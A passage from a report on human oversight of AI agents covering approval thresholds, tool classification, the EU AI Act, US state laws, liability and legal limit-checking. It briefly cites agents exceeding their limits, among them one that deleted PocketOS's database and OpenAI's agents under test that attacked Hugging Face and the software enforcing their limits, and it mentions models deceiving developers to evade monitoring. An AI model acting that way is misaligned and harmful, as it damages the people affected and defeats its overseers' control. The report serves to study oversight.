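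The thresholds are rough. The $585,000 figure is based on only six extra catches, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about $270,000 to $1.6 million. Better reviewers would also lower the thresholds. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused 76% of harmful requests and took 33 seconds per request. If they did as well when only one action in 10,000 was harmful, the threshold with no monitor would fall to about $7,300.

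The calculation also assumes that a refusal prevents all the harm and that refusing a harmless action has no downside. Both assumptions make review look better than it is, because agents often try another route after a refusal and people do refuse harmless actions.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how busy the reviewer already is. With no monitor, the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment would alone raise the threshold from about $19,600 to $66,700. Adding a doubtful action to the list therefore costs more than $0.33, because it makes the reviewer worse at judging important actions.

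*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that errors spread, since an agent builds later actions on earlier ones that nobody checked. It models the best share of actions to leave unreviewed as (*c* − *h*)/2*βh*, where *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* is how strongly errors spread. In its example, where the expected harm is a third of the review cost, people should review about a fifth of the actions, but they should review none if errors don't spread. This is a good argument for checking an agent's work from time to time even when each action carries little risk. But the model treats all actions as equally risky, and a deployer who knows which fifth is most dangerous can do much better by reviewing those actions than by reviewing a fifth at random.

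Money is a poor measure of some harms, because there is no agreed price for a death or for the exposure of someone's medical history. Averages can also hide losses large enough to ruin a firm. A firm that could absorb a hundred losses of $10,000 might not survive one of $1 million, and Knight's losses took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). And the organisation that pays for the review may not be the one that suffers. If an agent cancels a stranger's flight, the passenger may miss a wedding because the deployer skipped the $0.33 review.

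The test also leaves out decisions, such as whether to dismiss an employee, that people want a human to make on principle, regardless of the detection rate.

### Who classifies the actions

Deciding which actions need a person's decision could be as much work as reviewing them, though much of it needs doing only once for each tool. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use and classed 333 of them (62%) as having no effect. Their software treats anything it does not recognise as irreversible until someone classifies it.

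A tool's name is not always enough to classify an action. The researchers found that reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so "close tab" has no single correct class. A deployer who relies on an undo needs to test it on the actual system.

An agent could instead decide when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that it should ask when its confidence is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If asking costs $0.33 and an error costs $1,000, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.97% sure. The formula assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agent's confidence is accurate, but PocketOS's agent was confident and wrong. A rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is safer because it also sends irreversible actions and spending above a set budget to a person, however sure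 the agent is.

Classifications can also be wrong. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original ones, while 67 were more cautious and 6 were less so. Waghmare and Sufi also compared their classes with the labels that tool makers supply. Had the software used the makers' labels instead, it would have stopped asking a person about 20 of the 481 tools and started asking about 41 others. No one has established which set of classifications is right.

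Disagreement on this scale is a serious weakness, but it is not a reason to require approval for every action. A person at an approval prompt makes the same judgement about what an action could do, in about 20 seconds and often from a single line of text. People who classify tools in advance can take an hour, test whether recovery works and correct the list after an incident. When in doubt, they should choose the more cautious class only for actions that could do great harm, because doing so for every action would again produce too many prompts.

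### Good records that do not carry over

Yue had tried her agent on a small practice inbox, where it had worked well. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait. As with Anthropic's vending machine, the agent had done well in an easier setting.

Graduated autonomy can work if an agent's permissions are no broader than the evidence supports. An agent that has handled 1,000 refunds of under $20 has earned some trust with refunds of that size. If it moves to a larger inbox, a new model or a new group of customers, its operator should restore some of the earlier checks, at least for a while. The agent's record also has to come from a source other than the agent, and it has to account for mistakes that reviewers missed. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch can help estimate that number.

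Some actions should need a person's decision however good the agent's record is. A thousand correct deletions make a mistake in the next one less likely, but a mistake would do just as much damage. If a mistake could end the business, a person should probably still decide.

### Pressure to loosen the thresholds

Every approval slows an agent down, and companies sell agents partly on speed. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may arise because productive teams adopt the mode sooner, but the figure still gives managers a reason to remove approval prompts. Users loosen the rules too. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users who had written a rule to let shell commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

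Part of this is sensible, since many of those prompts protected nobody. The results on human review also support Anthropic's case against requiring approval of every action. But the same argument can be used to justify removing the few prompts that do matter, one at a time, without any single change looking reckless.

An organisation can make it harder to loosen its thresholds under deadline pressure by writing them down in advance and requiring a reason and a named person for each change. That person should not be someone whose own product is late. If an agent's record justifies a looser rule, the person should be able to cite that record.

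Self-interest will not always be enough to make firms adopt safeguards. Knight had not connected its limits to its orders, even though it would bear the losses itself. US law already required trading firms to have safeguards against such errors, but the SEC (2013), the US financial markets regulator, first enforced that rule with the $12 million Knight settlement in 2013.

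## Legal duties of human oversight

Most laws on overseeing AI require that someone be able to intervene, or that a company keep records and report accidents. They very rarely require a person to approve each action. The rule that Knight Capital broke likewise did not require a person to approve each order. Several of the AI laws have not yet taken effect, and some do not cover agents that a developer uses only internally.

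### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's general definitions cover them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI intended for listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement.

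Article 14 is the main provision on oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers, which the Act calls providers, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse what it does, and to use a stop button or similar control to bring it to "a halt in a safe state".

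*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but does not require one to be present. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare an approval requirement to a gate, which stays closed until a person opens it, and the power to override to a switch, which a person can use to interrupt a running process. They interpret Article 14 as requiring a switch and people who are prepared and able to use it.

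Article 14 requires approval in only one case, when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some police and border work is exempt. Since lawmakers required approval for this use but not for the others, it is hard to argue that the article requires close supervision in general.

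Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

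The Act also requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for developers. Six months may be too short to reveal unfair hiring, but the Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one.

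A log can also leave out how well people oversaw the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary records of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures of delegation and oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter clicked "reject" but not whether they had opened the application.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law entered into force six days earlier. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

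### A recruitment agent and a coding agent

Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails. The agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it would remain high-risk even if the employer added a human reviewer or split the job among several linked agents, which the Commission would assess as a whole. A tool that writes job descriptions would be exempt if a recruiter chose the qualifications, but not if the tool chose them.

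From December 2027, the employer would need a trained person with the authority to override the agent. It would also have to monitor the agent, keep its logs and inform applicants. But the AI Act would not require anyone to approve each rejection.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring this, and it already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions with significant effects on a person that are "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that many people read this as requiring a person in the loop. The restriction has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but an applicant who has consented can still ask for a human to step in.

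A recruiter who simply accepts the agent's ranking may not provide enough human involvement under the GDPR. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that recruiters follow closely. Even then, the GDPR would require a person to judge the outcome for each applicant, but the agent could still search, read and schedule by itself.

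Far fewer duties apply to coding agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the main rules for nine types of agent. For coding agents, it lists transparency rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products containing software. It does not list Article 14, so that article would probably not have applied to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

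The results differ because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and much less by how much damage its actions could do. A tool that can only rank CVs therefore faces stricter rules than one that can erase a company's records. This makes some sense in a law meant to protect fundamental rights, since a business can choose its tools and keep backups, while a job applicant has little say in how an employer screens CVs. But an agent can also affect people who had no say in choosing it, such as those who arrived to collect rental cars from PocketOS's customers.

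The way a developer markets a coding agent could affect whether it counts as high-risk. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. An agent sold only for writing software should therefore not count as high-risk, but it could if it were sold as an assistant for all office work, including hiring.

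A customer who turns a coding agent into a CV screener may take on the developer's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the amended Act, the original developer must then supply technical documents and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out adapting its product for high-risk use.

### Whether agents can meet Article 14

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes control that is difficult to achieve over agents. An overseer would have to understand in real time what the agent is doing and have the technical means to halt it and reverse its actions. But an agent may work too fast for anyone to follow, and some of its actions cannot be reversed.

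They also see a gap between the duties of developers and deployers. Developers must design a system so that people can oversee it and tell deployers which measures to take, but they think the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to implement complex measures. This may overstate the gap, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and refers to deployers implementing the developer's oversight measures.

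A third, harder problem is that a company building an agent on someone else's model must explain the agent's behaviour to overseers, but the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough detail for this. The code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk that developers of the most powerful models must assess, but gives little guidance on how to control an agent.

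Article 14 can also be read more flexibly. It requires that overseers have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and that the measures fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to read every action. An automated monitor could check them all and alert an overseer who can stop the agent, and the overseer would then be monitoring the agent with the help of software.

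*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can provide effective oversight by setting limits in advance. Baum and Laux say this differs from ordinary design because the limits apply to a particular use, and people revise them after inspecting how the system behaves. For example, nobody can intervene during a self-driving car's emergency stop, but someone can adjust the threshold that triggers the brakes.

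The flexible reading fits the text well for monitoring, but advance limits alone are probably not enough. Article 14 refers to disregarding or overriding a system "in any particular situation", and limits set in advance do not let anyone do that once the agent is running. Matching oversight to autonomy also suggests that a more independent agent needs stronger measures. A deployer would probably still need a working way to stop the agent and someone assigned to use it.

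On this reading, the objection that people can't follow agents in real time is much weaker, but the objection about halting and reversing them remains. Changes to the surrounding system may address it. For example, an employer could hold rejection emails until the next day so that a recruiter could still cancel them.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that learns from its own history may gradually become a different system from the one its developer assessed. The developer could reduce this problem by limiting what the agent remembers and testing each new version, but this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

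European standards bodies are working on a technical standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, which may settle some of these questions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and it is unlikely to consider how Article 14 applies to agents until the duties take effect.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy from the start, and to require approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends monitoring agents after deployment and checking over time whether human oversight still works.

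NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is the main US guidance on monitoring deployed systems, and it is voluntary. It recommends a plan for monitoring after deployment that covers appeals, overrides and incident response. It also calls for ways to shut down a system whose behaviour does not match its intended use. The framework applies to AI generally, so it gives little help in deciding which of an agent's actions need approval.

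Voluntary guidance can still affect a legal case. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests requiring human approval when an agent could do irreversible harm or needs to go beyond its assigned work. It also advises companies to document their practices, because good records can help show an investigator that they acted reasonably, though documents produced after an incident are less persuasive.

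### State laws, the White House accord and federal bills

The United States has no federal law that sets general oversight duties for AI agents. Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers of advanced models, six companies have accepted voluntary commitments, and members of Congress have made several proposals. Status is as of 5 December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Does it reach agents used only inside a developer? |
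|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Probably, since it resembles California's law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Probably, for the same reason |
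| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Possibly, depending on standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | Possibly, through a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before release | Not through the approval requirement if the model is never released |
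| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Yes, most directly |

None of these legal duties requires a person to approve each action an agent takes. The state laws mainly require plans and reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Independent audits go further because they can show whether a developer follows its plan.

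California's law deals with internal use most explicitly. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

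However, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A serious break-in by internal agents could therefore go unreported.

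Fines may do little to change developers' behavior. New York's law covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most about 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The publicity from a violation might influence developers more than the fine.

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up safety teams and hire auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are still to come. Those standards will determine whether the accord covers agents under test, but the commitments remain voluntary.

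All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act is best suited to a case like OpenAI's in July, because evaluators working inside a company could see models it had no plans to release. But it is the least advanced of the three, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

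### Internal use under the EU AI Act

EU law also has a gap, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. OpenAI's July tests would probably have been exempt because OpenAI intended them to stay inside a sandbox, even though the agents attacked a real company.

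Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The duty therefore may not cover the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

The exemption does not cover every internal use. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service when it first uses its own system for the intended purpose. A company that built a recruitment agent and used it on its own applicants in the EU would therefore have to follow the high-risk rules, even if it never sold the agent. These rules would usually not apply to an internal coding agent, because writing software is not a high-risk use.

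Hugging Face's Clement Delangue wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their agents did and what engineers had asked for. This would let outsiders find problems that a company had missed or ignored. But such records can contain stolen passwords, private data and descriptions of unpatched flaws. Companies could instead give a regulator or auditor full access and publish a redacted version, which would keep most of the benefit with less risk.

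### Liability instead of prescribed supervision

The law can also make companies pay for the harm their agents do and let them choose the precautions. This has an advantage over requiring human approval, because a company that expects to pay for a deleted database has a reason to use whatever protects the database best. That might be an access token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletions take effect or an automated monitor, and it might cost much less than having a person read every command.

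How far this works depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes strict liability for deployers of agents as an open question. Blycha, Myint and colleagues worry that companies could not manage or insure such a large risk without better ways to trace responsibility.

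They also argue that negligence law already covers agents. Enough agents have exceeded their instructions that deployers should expect it, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying it could not have predicted the particular mistake. A responsible director would therefore insist on limits to an agent's authority and a way to withdraw it. Courts have been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court let a claim proceed that the software company Workday had acted as employers' agent when its AI screened job applicants.

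EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers software, and a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. But it compensates only individuals, and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A business that lost its database, as PocketOS did, would have to rely on contracts or other law.

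Liability is hard to enforce when victims cannot prove who caused the harm, as in the example of the wrong ink cartridge. Fear of lawsuits could also lead a company to keep fewer records, though Mayer Brown's advice suggests that missing records can count against the company. Legal duties to keep logs therefore support liability as well as monitoring.

Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harms that are larger than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 million deploys an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $10,000, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose. It would have little financial reason to buy a $50,000 safeguard that removed the risk, although the expected harm prevented would be 20 times the safeguard's price. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could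 judge the risk well enough to charge careless companies more.

Liability can also encourage companies to add approval prompts that serve mainly as a "moral crumple zone", shifting blame to the person who clicks "approve". To prevent this, courts would have to ask whether that person could make a real decision.

California is testing how far existing law reaches with a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. The court has yet to decide these allegations.

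The case matters for oversight because it concerns internal company testing, which the EU Act largely exempts. The state's complaint is about safeguards and monitoring, so the state could win without showing that people should have approved each action. The state may benefit from OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI can reply that this is clear only in hindsight.

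If California wins, developers will have a strong reason to monitor their internal agents even where no statute requires it. If California loses because OpenAI had no clear legal duty to monitor its own, supporters of the federal bills will have a better argument for creating that duty.

### Building legal limits into an agent's operation

Liability usually operates after the harm. Blycha and colleagues propose checking whether an agent may lawfully act before it does so. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would work roughly as follows:

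1. An independent registry links each agent to an identified person or company.
2. That person or company attaches machine-readable legal terms to the agent, setting out what it may do.
3. Software checks each action against those terms, and against the laws that apply to it.
4. The system records the result, and withdrawing the agent's authority acts as a legal kill switch.

For example, a shopping agent might be authorized to spend up to $40 on ink. The system would refuse a $60 order and record whose limit applied. The check would not rely on the agent following its instructions, and the record would make it easier to identify who was responsible for a purchase.

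A spending cap is easy to check, but many legal rules are not. Whether a company took "reasonable" care depends on the circumstances, and judges disagree about it. AULA allows for terms that software has to interpret by their meaning, probably using an AI model. That model would make the same kinds of errors as any other automated monitor, and a record that an action was "lawful" might make people too confident that it was.

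The check also protects only against agents that have to pass through it. Unregistered agents could operate outside the system, and capable agents might attack the software that enforces the limits, as OpenAI's did in July. Requiring registration would help if banks and other services refused unregistered agents, but whoever ran the registry would then have great power over who could use an agent.

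Blycha and colleagues say the proposal's limits include the difficulty of drafting the terms and the problem of outsiders, and they leave testing it in practice as an open question. A company can already use parts of the proposal without the whole system, by naming a person responsible for each agent, capping what the agent may spend or delete, and enforcing those caps outside the model. Someone still has to set the caps correctly, as the PocketOS deletion showed.
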